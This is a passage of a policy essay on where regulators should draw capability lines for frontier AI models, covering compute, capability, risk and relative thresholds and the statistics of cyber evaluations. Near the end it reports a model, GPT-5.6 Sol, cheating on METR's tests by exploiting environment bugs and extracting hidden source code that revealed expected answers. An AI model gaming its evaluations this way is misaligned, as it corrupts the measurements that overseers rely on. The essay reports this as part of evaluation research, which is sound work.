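where a and b are the scores of the two versions. The researchers considered using only the largest single difference, but preferred the sum because it accumulates over successive upgrades. If three upgrades each raise a different ability by 2 points, the sum reaches 6 while the largest difference stays at 2. The sum accumulates in this way only as long as later upgrades do not reverse earlier ones.

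The other method is to give both versions the same multiple-choice questions and measure how often they agree, correcting for agreement by chance. If the observed agreement is A and two independent models of the same accuracy would agree at a rate of C, the similarity is (A − C) / (1 − C). With A at 0.9 and C at 0.6, it is 0.75. The similarity is 1 for two versions that always make the same choice with complete confidence, and 0 for two that agree no more often than chance.

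Comparing ability scores and comparing individual answers can give conflicting results. Two versions may have equal ability scores but get different questions right. An upgraded model may also give the same answers as before to every easier question but solve a class of harder ones for the first time. Most answers would then match, although the model had become much more capable. The second case is more worrying for anyone enforcing a capability threshold, and comparing ability scores is the better way to detect it.

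Pacchiardi and colleagues also prefer ability scores, because breadth of ability defines a general-purpose model. But they accept that broad scores can miss an improvement in a few specific tasks. A regulator worried about cyberattacks should therefore compare cyber ability on its own, since a sharp rise there may barely change the broad score.

They did not propose a cutoff for either method. They think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. A cutoff is needed because even a single model varies a little from one run to the next, but where to put it is mostly a policy choice. They add that they lacked data on how many altered models each possible cutoff would classify as new, which regulators would need.

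Testing every altered model also takes work, so the researchers looked for signs of change that are easier to measure, such as compute, cost or the amount of new data. These signs are hard to use because some fine-tuning methods need far less computation than others, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. The researchers recommend experiments that apply one method at different strengths to several models and measure how much their abilities change. The Commission cites no such experiments for its one-third test, which it bases on an expectation that a modification of that size will change the model significantly.

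### When developers test again

Developers' policies mostly set out when a model has changed enough to need new tests, rather than when it counts as a new model. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published policies, nine of which cover how often to test.

Anthropic used to have numerical triggers for a full assessment. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required one if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model fully assessed. That meant either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for better training methods, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Small upgrades added up, because Anthropic compared each new version with the last one it had fully assessed.

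The equivalent trigger in version 3.0, which applied when Mythos Preview came out, has no numerical threshold. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it has to publish a discussion of the changed risks if it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report. Under this wording, it judged Mythos Preview significantly more capable than Opus 4.6.

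A critic argued in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* that the company had probably broken this rule. Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April, but some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Whether that was a breach depends on the meaning of "publicly deploy", which the policy does not define. The critic would count any access outside the company. A separate 30-day deadline covers models in internal use that pose significant extra risks, but the 30 days start only once Anthropic has determined that a model qualifies, and the company has set no deadline for that decision. Without one, the developer can choose when to apply its measure of change, so even a well-chosen measure will not work.

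OpenAI takes a different approach in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. The framework covers any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company's existing safeguards report does not address. An incremental update counts if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in ability. A significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or publishing its weights, may also count. Whether a model might have reached a particular level therefore matters more than the size of the latest step, though OpenAI still decides for itself what is plausible.

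California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, covers a model once its training passes 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and other material modifications that a developer applies to an earlier model. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what qualifies.

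### Three upgrades that are each too small

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then upgrades it three times, using 1.5 × 10^25 operations each time. Each upgrade adds 25% of the original compute. Together they add 75%, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10^26.

| Rule | Treatment of the three upgrades |
|---|---|
| EU guidelines, original developer upgrades | One model throughout, with continuous duties to assess risk |
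| EU guidelines, another company upgrades | Each upgrade falls below the 2 × 10^25 needed to reach one third; the text does not settle whether to add them up |
| EU code of practice | A new assessment before any upgrade that materially changes the model's abilities |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | 1.75 times the original compute, well short of fourfold unless training methods also improved; six months of accumulated upgrades would still trigger an assessment |
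| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Anthropic judges whether the model is "significantly more capable"; the next Risk Report covers it in any case |
| OpenAI, version 2 | New tests if an upgrade might plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not address |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Each upgrade is half the size of the fine-tuning cutoff |
| SB 53 | The third upgrade takes the model past 10^26, so it becomes a frontier model |

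If another company makes the upgrades, the result depends on whether officials add them together or measure each one against the version immediately before it. The three total 4.5 × 10^25, more than twice the amount needed. Measured separately, they come to 25%, 20% and about 17%, all below one third. The Commission could still decide that the combined change was significant, since one third is only an indication. That decision would be harder to justify if three separate companies made one upgrade each.

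The fallback figure for companies that do not know the original compute is 3.3 × 10^24. The first upgrade alone is more than four times that, so such a company would immediately become the provider of the modified model. Oddly, a company that knew the original figure could use six times as much compute before becoming the provider.

SB 53 covers the third upgrade because the original model in the example used fairly close to 10^26 operations. If it had used 2 × 10^26, every version would have been a frontier model, and the developer would have used its own criteria to decide whether any upgrade was a substantial modification.

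### Closing the gaps

Officials can deal with small steps by comparing each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so that all the increases since then count. With a cutoff of one third, the first upgrade in the example would pass without new tests. The second would bring the total increase to 50% and trigger an assessment. The third would add about 17% to the newly assessed version and need no further tests. If each step were looked at separately, none of these upgrades would require an assessment.

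A rule based on training compute misses changes that don't show up in that compute, such as new tools or longer running time. A time limit, such as the six months in the code of practice and in Anthropic's earlier policy, catches these too. If nothing important has changed, the time limit adds little work for the developer, because the new tests should be quick to interpret.

The way developers count compute also has gaps. The European Commission requires them to include operations spent on generating training data that is not public, but when they train a smaller model on a larger one's output, they don't have to include the compute that trained the larger model. The Commission also accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error. A company could report in good faith that a modification took 1.9 × 10^25 operations when it took 2.4 × 10^25, and so stay below the one-third mark in the example.

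Officials can easily deal with renaming by defining a model by its origin instead of its name. A fresh pre-training run is harder to deal with because, under the EU's lifecycle rule, it creates a new model even if the result can do exactly what the old one could. A restriction on every model above a stated level of ability would cover the replacement, but a restriction on a particular model and its descendants would not. Few developers could afford to avoid a restriction this way. Still, rules about what counts as a new model are more useful for deciding when a model needs testing again than for deciding which models to restrict.

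### One model sold as two products

None of these tests can settle whether the line can fall between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because only their safeguards and permitted users differ. If the line applies to the model, both fall on the same side. If it applies to the product, meaning the model together with its safeguards and access rules, Mythos 5 could be above the line and Fable 5 below.

In the EU, a developer can try to show that a model above the compute threshold carries no systemic risk, but the European Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument for this. Safeguards count only as a way of meeting the duties that follow from being classified as a systemic risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the definition in President Biden's 2023 executive order also included models that developers supplied with technical safeguards against dangerous uses.

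The US government's restrictions in June 2026 did not follow either approach consistently. The order of 12 June covered both products, as a threshold applied to the underlying model would. Officials then eased it for Mythos 5 alone and lifted it fully once Fable 5 had a new classifier, although neither step required a change to the underlying model.

The main argument for applying the threshold to the product is that customers can only use what the developer sells them. Restricting Fable 5 because of abilities its customers cannot use would deprive them of a useful product for little benefit.

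But safeguards can fail. If someone found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, the product could cross the threshold without Anthropic changing anything. Separate classifiers also don't protect against a thief who copies the weights, or against employees who can access the model without the classifiers and misuse it.

A regulator can use different approaches for different duties. Rules on protecting the weights, use inside the company and testing the model's full abilities should depend on the underlying model, while rules on who may buy access should depend on the product. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would then need equally strong protection against theft, but only Mythos 5 would need a list of approved customers. If someone found a serious jailbreak, officials would have to reconsider who could buy Fable 5, but they would not need to retest the underlying model unless Anthropic had also changed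 it.

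## Choosing the quantity to measure

Once officials know which model or product a line applies to, they need something to measure. Lawmakers, companies and researchers have used or proposed four quantities: the compute used in training, what the model can do in tests, the estimated risk of releasing it, and how it compares with the best model of the day.

| Quantity | When officials can know it | How a developer can game it | What it does along a model line |
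|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Roughly, before training starts | Get ability in ways that use little training compute | Can stay level or fall while ability rises |
| Tested capability | After training and testing | Test weakly, so that the model looks less able | Follows the abilities that the tests cover |
| Estimated risk | After testing, with assumptions about attackers and defences | Choose favourable assumptions | Can change while the model stays the same |
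| Position relative to the best model | Once rivals' results are available | Choose the comparisons that suit it | Always covers the leader and drops older models |

The first three are connected. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that more training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk. None of these links is exact. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure but the furthest from the harm that officials care about.

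### The 10^26 and 10^25 lines

Training compute is the total number of operations used in training, not the speed at which they are performed. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Ten thousand of them would take about a year to reach 10^26. Assuming optimistic rental prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips would cost about $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations and $7 million for one of 10^25.

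The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which defined the models it covered in two ways. One definition listed dangerous abilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. The other used the 10^26 figure. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that this number was a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote more detailed technical conditions. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, report how they protected the model's weights and share the results of safety tests.

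President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same number and reserves its strictest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an essay published by the Center for Data Innovation, New York and Illinois have since adopted California's definition, and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would put it into federal law.

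The EU's line, at 10^25 operations, is ten times lower than the American one. Developers whose models pass it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but they can try to rebut the presumption that their models carry systemic risk. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all exceed it, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The American figure was meant for future models, since no model on the market had reached it in 2023.

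Regulators like compute because it lets them act early. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them and can estimate the compute in advance. A government can then require strong protection against theft of the model while it is still in training. Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. A developer might, however, be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without giving up much ability. A high compute threshold also spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford such runs.

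They also see an advantage in that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, could verify the figures without seeing the model. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the existing rules still rely on developers' own reports, with no independent technical check. Outside estimates are too rough to replace one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 operations but labels the figure speculative and considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 likely. That range is too wide for anyone outside Anthropic to tell whether the model is above California's line.

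### How many models will cross

A compute threshold that covers a handful of models when lawmakers set it may cover hundreds a few years later. In Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model above 10^26 FLOP is Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. The median projection is 10 such models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2030 projection is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms.

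These totals include only models that Epoch AI classes as notable, and count each large training run once, however many versions the developer makes from it. A law that treats every upgraded version as a separate model would cover more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses a different method and reaches broadly similar results, forecasting 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028 and 103 to 306 above 10^25. Both forecasts date from the first half of 2025 and assume that developers will keep increasing their compute much as they had before.

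### What compute misses

In Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the researchers conclude that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. Each earlier generation had used roughly a hundred times more than the last. Had OpenAI kept to that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

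The explanation is post-training, which is all the training done after pre-training. Until late 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New methods for training models to reason through a problem then made post-training far more productive. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. In this example, a developer using the new methods could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

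If a government had set a compute threshold between these two models, it would have restricted the older, generally weaker one but not the newer one. Epoch AI expected the dip in compute to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5. But even a temporary reversal is a serious problem for anyone judging a particular release.

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training compute. They knew that post-training could add as much ability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, but it usually took only about 1% as many operations as pre-training, and developers repeated it so often that measuring it each time would be a burden. Their recommendation is now harder to justify because developers have since increased post-training compute very quickly. The EU counts both stages, which is better, but it still treats an operation used to train reasoning as equal to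 one used to train text prediction, even when the first adds much more ability.

Better training methods also weaken a fixed line, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI reports estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. If a developer needed 10^26 operations to reach some level of ability in 2023, three years later it would need about 1.7 × 10^25 at the slow rate, or 7 × 10^23 at the fast rate, which is well below even the EU's line.

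A developer can also obtain a more capable model without doing a large training run itself. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. None of the compute rules it reviews attaches a duty to longer computation at the time of answering. Maldonado adds distillation, which costs a fraction of the cost of training a large model. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the legislature removed that provision in March 2026.

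According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored computing clusters and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. Developers could undermine the first condition by spreading one training run across many small clusters. Better training methods and distillation threaten the second.

### Tested capability

A capability threshold avoids much of this, because it applies however the developer produced the ability. If a distilled model can complete a network attack unaided, it crosses the same line as a model that cost a hundred times more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all base their safety policies on such thresholds.

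The drawback is that testers need a model to test, so by the time they find a dangerous ability, the weights already exist and a thief could copy them. Developers can test checkpoints during training, but the finished model may be more capable.

A developer can also make a model look weaker than it is by testing it half-heartedly, for example without tools or with too little time. Heim and Koessler therefore want testers to use fine-tuning and other improvements to bring out everything a model can do. If the threshold is a score on a narrow test, such as one set of hacking exercises, the developer also has a reason to keep that score down while the model improves at attacks the test leaves out.

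The May 2024 version of SB 1047, a California bill that was later vetoed, combined a compute threshold with a capability test. Besides models above the threshold, it covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so a model that matched that performance with less compute would still have been covered. Legislators later replaced this clause with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which could only shrink the set of covered models. The original clause relied on tests of general performance, so it would have been a poor guide to particular dangers anyway.

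### Estimated risk

Capability is only an indirect measure of harm. The damage a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are and how well their targets can defend themselves. A risk threshold limits harm directly, by specifying a likelihood and a severity. American aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing safely no more than once per billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

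*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk is the right quantity in principle, but that officials can't rely on it because it is too hard to estimate. The paper proposes using risk to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model could lead to harm, step by step, and then find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, so testers only have to check whether a model has reached it.

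Suppose that 20 groups try to black out a city each year, and that each independently has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^20 ≈ 2%.

If a model raised each group's chance to 0.15%, the total yearly risk would rise to about 3%. A government willing to accept an increase of one percentage point would set the capability threshold at about that level of help. With 200 groups instead of 20, the same help would raise the yearly risk from 18% to 26%, and the government would have to set the threshold far lower.

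Nobody knows how many such groups there are, or how much a given model would help them. Experiments can address how much the model would help, but the number of groups depends on intentions that people hide, and it can change overnight. An unchanged model could therefore cross a risk threshold because a new group of attackers had formed, then drop back below it when the power company improved its defences.

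Koessler and colleagues add that a company with a risk threshold has a reason to produce low risk estimates. Even people who agree on the estimates may disagree about how to weigh benefits against harms and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them.

Even a rough risk estimate is useful because officials have to write down their assumptions to make it. It can also show that a cyber threshold allows far more risk than a biological one. The researchers found that companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause a catastrophe and paid little attention to how likely that was. Anyone who ignores likelihood may restrict a model because of an attack that almost nobody would attempt. Deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable also makes it harder for a company to rationalize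 its new model's risk afterwards.

### Position relative to the best model

Some definitions of a frontier model set no fixed level. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, uses the term for a model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving target, which would mean the Commission has to raise the 10^25 figure as the best models improve.

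A simple rule illustrates the effect. It covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. The table applies this rule to Epoch AI's estimates, which put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. The last row is hypothetical, and a dash means the model did not exist yet.

| Largest run so far | Cutoff | GPT-4 | GPT-4.5 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^24 | Covered | – | – |
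| Gemini 1.0 Ultra: 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^24 | Covered | – | – |
| Grok 3: 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A future model: 6 × 10^27 | 6 × 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

GPT-4 leaves the covered set when Grok 3 arrives, although GPT-4 itself has not changed. The future model in the last row removes the other two as well. The leading model is always covered, because it has more than a tenth of its own compute. It would stay covered even if years of testing found it harmless, and it would stay covered permanently if developers stopped making better models. Relative rules based on capability also always cover the leading model, since it cannot be a year behind itself.

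A relative threshold, tied to the largest training run, could help regulators plan their work, because *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. People also understand the newest models' abilities least, which is a good reason to test them first.

A model's capability relative to its rivals is a poor basis for deciding who may buy it. If a model can help an amateur attack a hospital's network, a rival's better model makes it safer only to the extent that defenders can use the better one. A relative threshold would also restrict the most capable model even if it were harmless. Relative capability can help officials choose which models to test, but restrictions need to be based on a fixed level of ability or risk.

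EU law may contain a version of this problem. According to Maldonado, developers rebut the 10^25 presumption by showing that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which the developer of the most capable model cannot do. Heim and Koessler describe the rebuttal more broadly, as a chance to show that the model poses no systemic risk, so on their reading that developer could succeed if its model were harmless.

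### A cheap screen followed by tests

Since compute is easy to measure early and capability is a better guide to danger, Heim and Koessler suggest using them in sequence. Developers whose models exceed a public compute threshold would first have to notify the regulator, protect their models' weights and test the models. Further safeguards would depend on the test results, and a developer whose model proves harmless could drop the early precautions. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which Heim co-wrote with Pistillo, Van Arsdale and others, also describes a compute threshold as a "filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

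Regulators in other fields also use thresholds that trigger only an investigation. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts its ecological risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the risk more fully only if it does. The EU requires online platforms to assess the risks they pose to society once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union.

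The sequence keeps costs down because most developers can see from one public number that they have no duties, and regulators can limit their expensive tests to a few models. Companies above the line know before training begins that their models will be tested.

The screen's main weakness is that officials never test a model that falls below it. If the screen catches a share s of all dangerous models and the tests detect a share t of those, together they catch s × t. With s at 80% and t at 90%, they catch 72%, and even perfect tests could not raise that above 80%. As developers get more capability from distillation, post-training and longer running time, s falls.

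Officials can reduce this loss by adding a second way for the rules to cover a model. The European Commission may classify a model below the 10^25 compute threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities, its number of users or similar evidence. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) doubts that this will add many models, because the EU's AI Office cannot evaluate every model and will probably rely on the compute threshold and on watching a few well-known companies. He wrote before the Act's rules for these models took effect, but a small office still has to choose which models to examine.

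Critics also object to the specific numbers. Maldonado writes that there is "no strong technical basis" for them, and she is right that nobody has shown that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which contain compute figures. All four would ban training above a threshold, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and three would require licences or monitoring from a threshold that ranges from 10^22 to 10^25. Experts with good evidence about where danger starts would not differ by a factor of a thousand, though some of the spread comes from how cautious each proposal aims to be.

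The objection is much stronger against a ban than against a screen. Heim and Koessler say the choice of number determines whether regulators look only at models larger than any yet built, at the current leaders too, or also at the models just behind them. In 2023 the US government took the first option, and the EU took the second. Both could ask for test results without knowing exactly where danger begins. But a screen needs evidence that the models below it are mostly harmless, which regulators can get by testing a sample of them. Whoever has the authority to revise the number needs to do so as that evidence changes.

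Maldonado proposes that CAISI, the testing body within the Commerce Department, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. This would make the law apply to the right models, but if it replaced the compute line, developers would have to test a model to find out whether the law required them to test it. The law would avoid this problem if it covered any model that either crossed a compute line or met a capability test.

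A compute screen cannot separate neighbouring releases once a developer routinely trains its top models with more than 10^26 operations, because the new release and its predecessor both exceed the threshold. Officials who want to restrict the new release and leave its predecessor on sale have to justify the distinction with test results.

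## Testing whether a release differs from the one before

To justify restricting only the newest release, tests have to show that it can do something harmful that its predecessor could not. They also have to compare it with rivals' models, because a customer who cannot get one model can buy another. Added capability is what a release lets people do that models already available do not. A release can be much better than its predecessor and still add very little if a competitor's model can already do the same things.

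Tests in 2026 mostly showed steady progress in general ability and faster progress in cyber ability, but they were much worse at distinguishing one model from the next.

### General ability and cyber ability

Epoch AI combines a model's results on many standard tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5 scored 162.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in the same table. The June order restricted Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5 Pro, and a gap of 0.8 points could not justify treating them differently. But a broad score can miss a sharp rise in cyber ability, and the size of a point depends on the statistical method that combines the tests.

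The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, wrote that Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend" on this index. He relied on a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam that compared the model with those of all developers. Mythos Preview did break the trend among Claude models, which had been scoring well below OpenAI's, by moving narrowly ahead. The Claude trend is probably the one to use for predicting Anthropic's next model, but anyone deciding whether a release adds to what customers can already get should compare it with the whole industry.

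Cyber tests gave a different result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets models "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which they must break into a system and retrieve a hidden item. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or part of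 a new, faster trend.

It had good reason to be cautious, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and it had timed few people on them. Even with a tight limit on how much text they could use, Mythos Preview completed all six every time and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. These results show that both models were better than earlier ones, but not by how much.

Marcus and AISI looked at different abilities, so they do not contradict each other. Anyone defending a line based on cyber risk can accept that general progress was smooth.

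### How small gains complete a long attack

Steady improvement can cause a sudden practical change when a task has many steps that must all succeed. AISI built such a task, a simulated attack on a company network called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Opus 4.6 had completed 16 steps on average and Mythos Preview 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of its 10 runs.

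If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and success or failure at one step doesn't affect the others, its chance of completing all 32 steps is p^32.

| Reliability at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

A model whose reliability per step rises from 90% to 98% gets only a little better at each step, but it goes from almost never completing the attack to completing it about half the time. On the same assumption, completing 3 runs in 10 corresponds to 96.3% reliability per step, and completing 6 in 10 corresponds to 98.4%. The completion rate is what matters to an attacker who wants the whole network and could not do the remaining steps himself. A line can therefore mark a real change in danger even if the underlying skills improved smoothly.

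The independence assumption leaves out differences in difficulty between steps. A single step that a model cannot do will stop every run, however reliable the model is on the others. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested failed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which targets industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows a similar pattern in software tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

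AISI's averages suggest that the later steps of The Last Ones may be harder than the earlier ones. If all steps were equally hard and each run ended at the first failed step, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and it should have completed about two runs in ten. It completed none. Mythos Preview's average of 22 would imply 97.6% and four or five completed runs, but it completed three. Both shortfalls could also be due to chance.

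The formula also doesn't account for a model noticing a failed step and trying another way in, which raises its chances. Attackers can also repeat the whole attack. With a 3% chance per run, 20 independent runs give about an even chance of at least one success, so the weakest model in the table could still be dangerous to a company that doesn't notice failed attacks. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms.

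### What ten runs can show

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

The newer checkpoint completed 6 of its 10 runs and the older one completed 3 of 10, but this difference is not reliable evidence that the newer one was better. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. If the two checkpoints were equally good, their 9 successes would fall at random between the two groups of ten runs, and a split at least as uneven as 6 and 3 would occur about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they call a difference reliable.

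| Comparison on The Last Ones | Completed runs, out of 10 each | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint | 0 and 3 | p ≈ 0.21 |
| First and later Mythos Preview checkpoints | 3 and 6 | p ≈ 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 and the later Mythos Preview checkpoint | 3 and 6 | p ≈ 0.37 |
| Opus 4.6 and the later Mythos Preview checkpoint | 0 and 6 | p ≈ 0.01 |

Opus 4.6 may have been able to complete the attack even though it failed all ten times. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, so the failures are compatible with any true success rate up to 26% (a one-sided 95% bound). On completed runs alone, the evidence in April that Mythos Preview had overtaken its predecessor was weak. The average number of steps is better evidence because it uses every run, including the unfinished ones, and the capture-the-flag results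 also favoured Mythos Preview. The later checkpoint is clearly ahead of Opus 4.6 even on completed runs.

Similarly, equal scores don't prove that two models perform equally well. GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview checkpoint each completed 3 of 10 runs, but their true completion rates could differ by roughly 40 percentage points in either direction. Testers would need more than 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%. Still, GPT-5.5 was publicly available when the Commerce Department acted in June, and it scored the same on this test as the model Anthropic had withheld in April.

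Very large differences show up even in a few runs. In December 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Even if Sol had failed only twice, the probability of both failures falling to Sol would be 1 in 91 if the two models were equally capable.

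Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists caveats that mostly concern how far the result applies to real companies. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, one of the standard Windows protections was off, and a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network. These problems affect the comparison with Sol less, since Sol faced the same network and still failed. AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

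The cost of extra runs is a weak excuse for small samples. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, so 40 runs would cost about $7,000 and could be done in parallel. That is small compared with the harm of wrongly withdrawing a product or wrongly leaving it on sale. Building the tests is much harder than running them. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and, according to Engadget, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it.

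### When a model outgrows the test

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes an expert, that a model has an even chance of completing. The 95% interval for an early version of Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, which is inside that range, so one could not conclude from this measure alone that the newer model was better.

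The test suite mainly lacks long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but it still warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Historically, its confidence intervals extended about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but METR still sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A threshold that separated two models by such a small difference would depend mostly on noise.

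Estimates made without direct measurement were higher. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours for Mythos Preview, more than two working weeks. It found some support in Anthropic's report that the model had completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert over 40 hours. But three tasks are a very small sample, and 87 hours is above the top of METR's interval.

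Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the results at 80% look less dramatic. His objection is strong against claims that a model can replace software engineers, since an employer needs work that is nearly always right. It is weaker against a cyber threshold, because an attacker who can try again may accept a model that fails half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol raised another problem by cheating on the tests. It exploited bugs in the test environment and used methods the tasks did not allow, in one case extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts.

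| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

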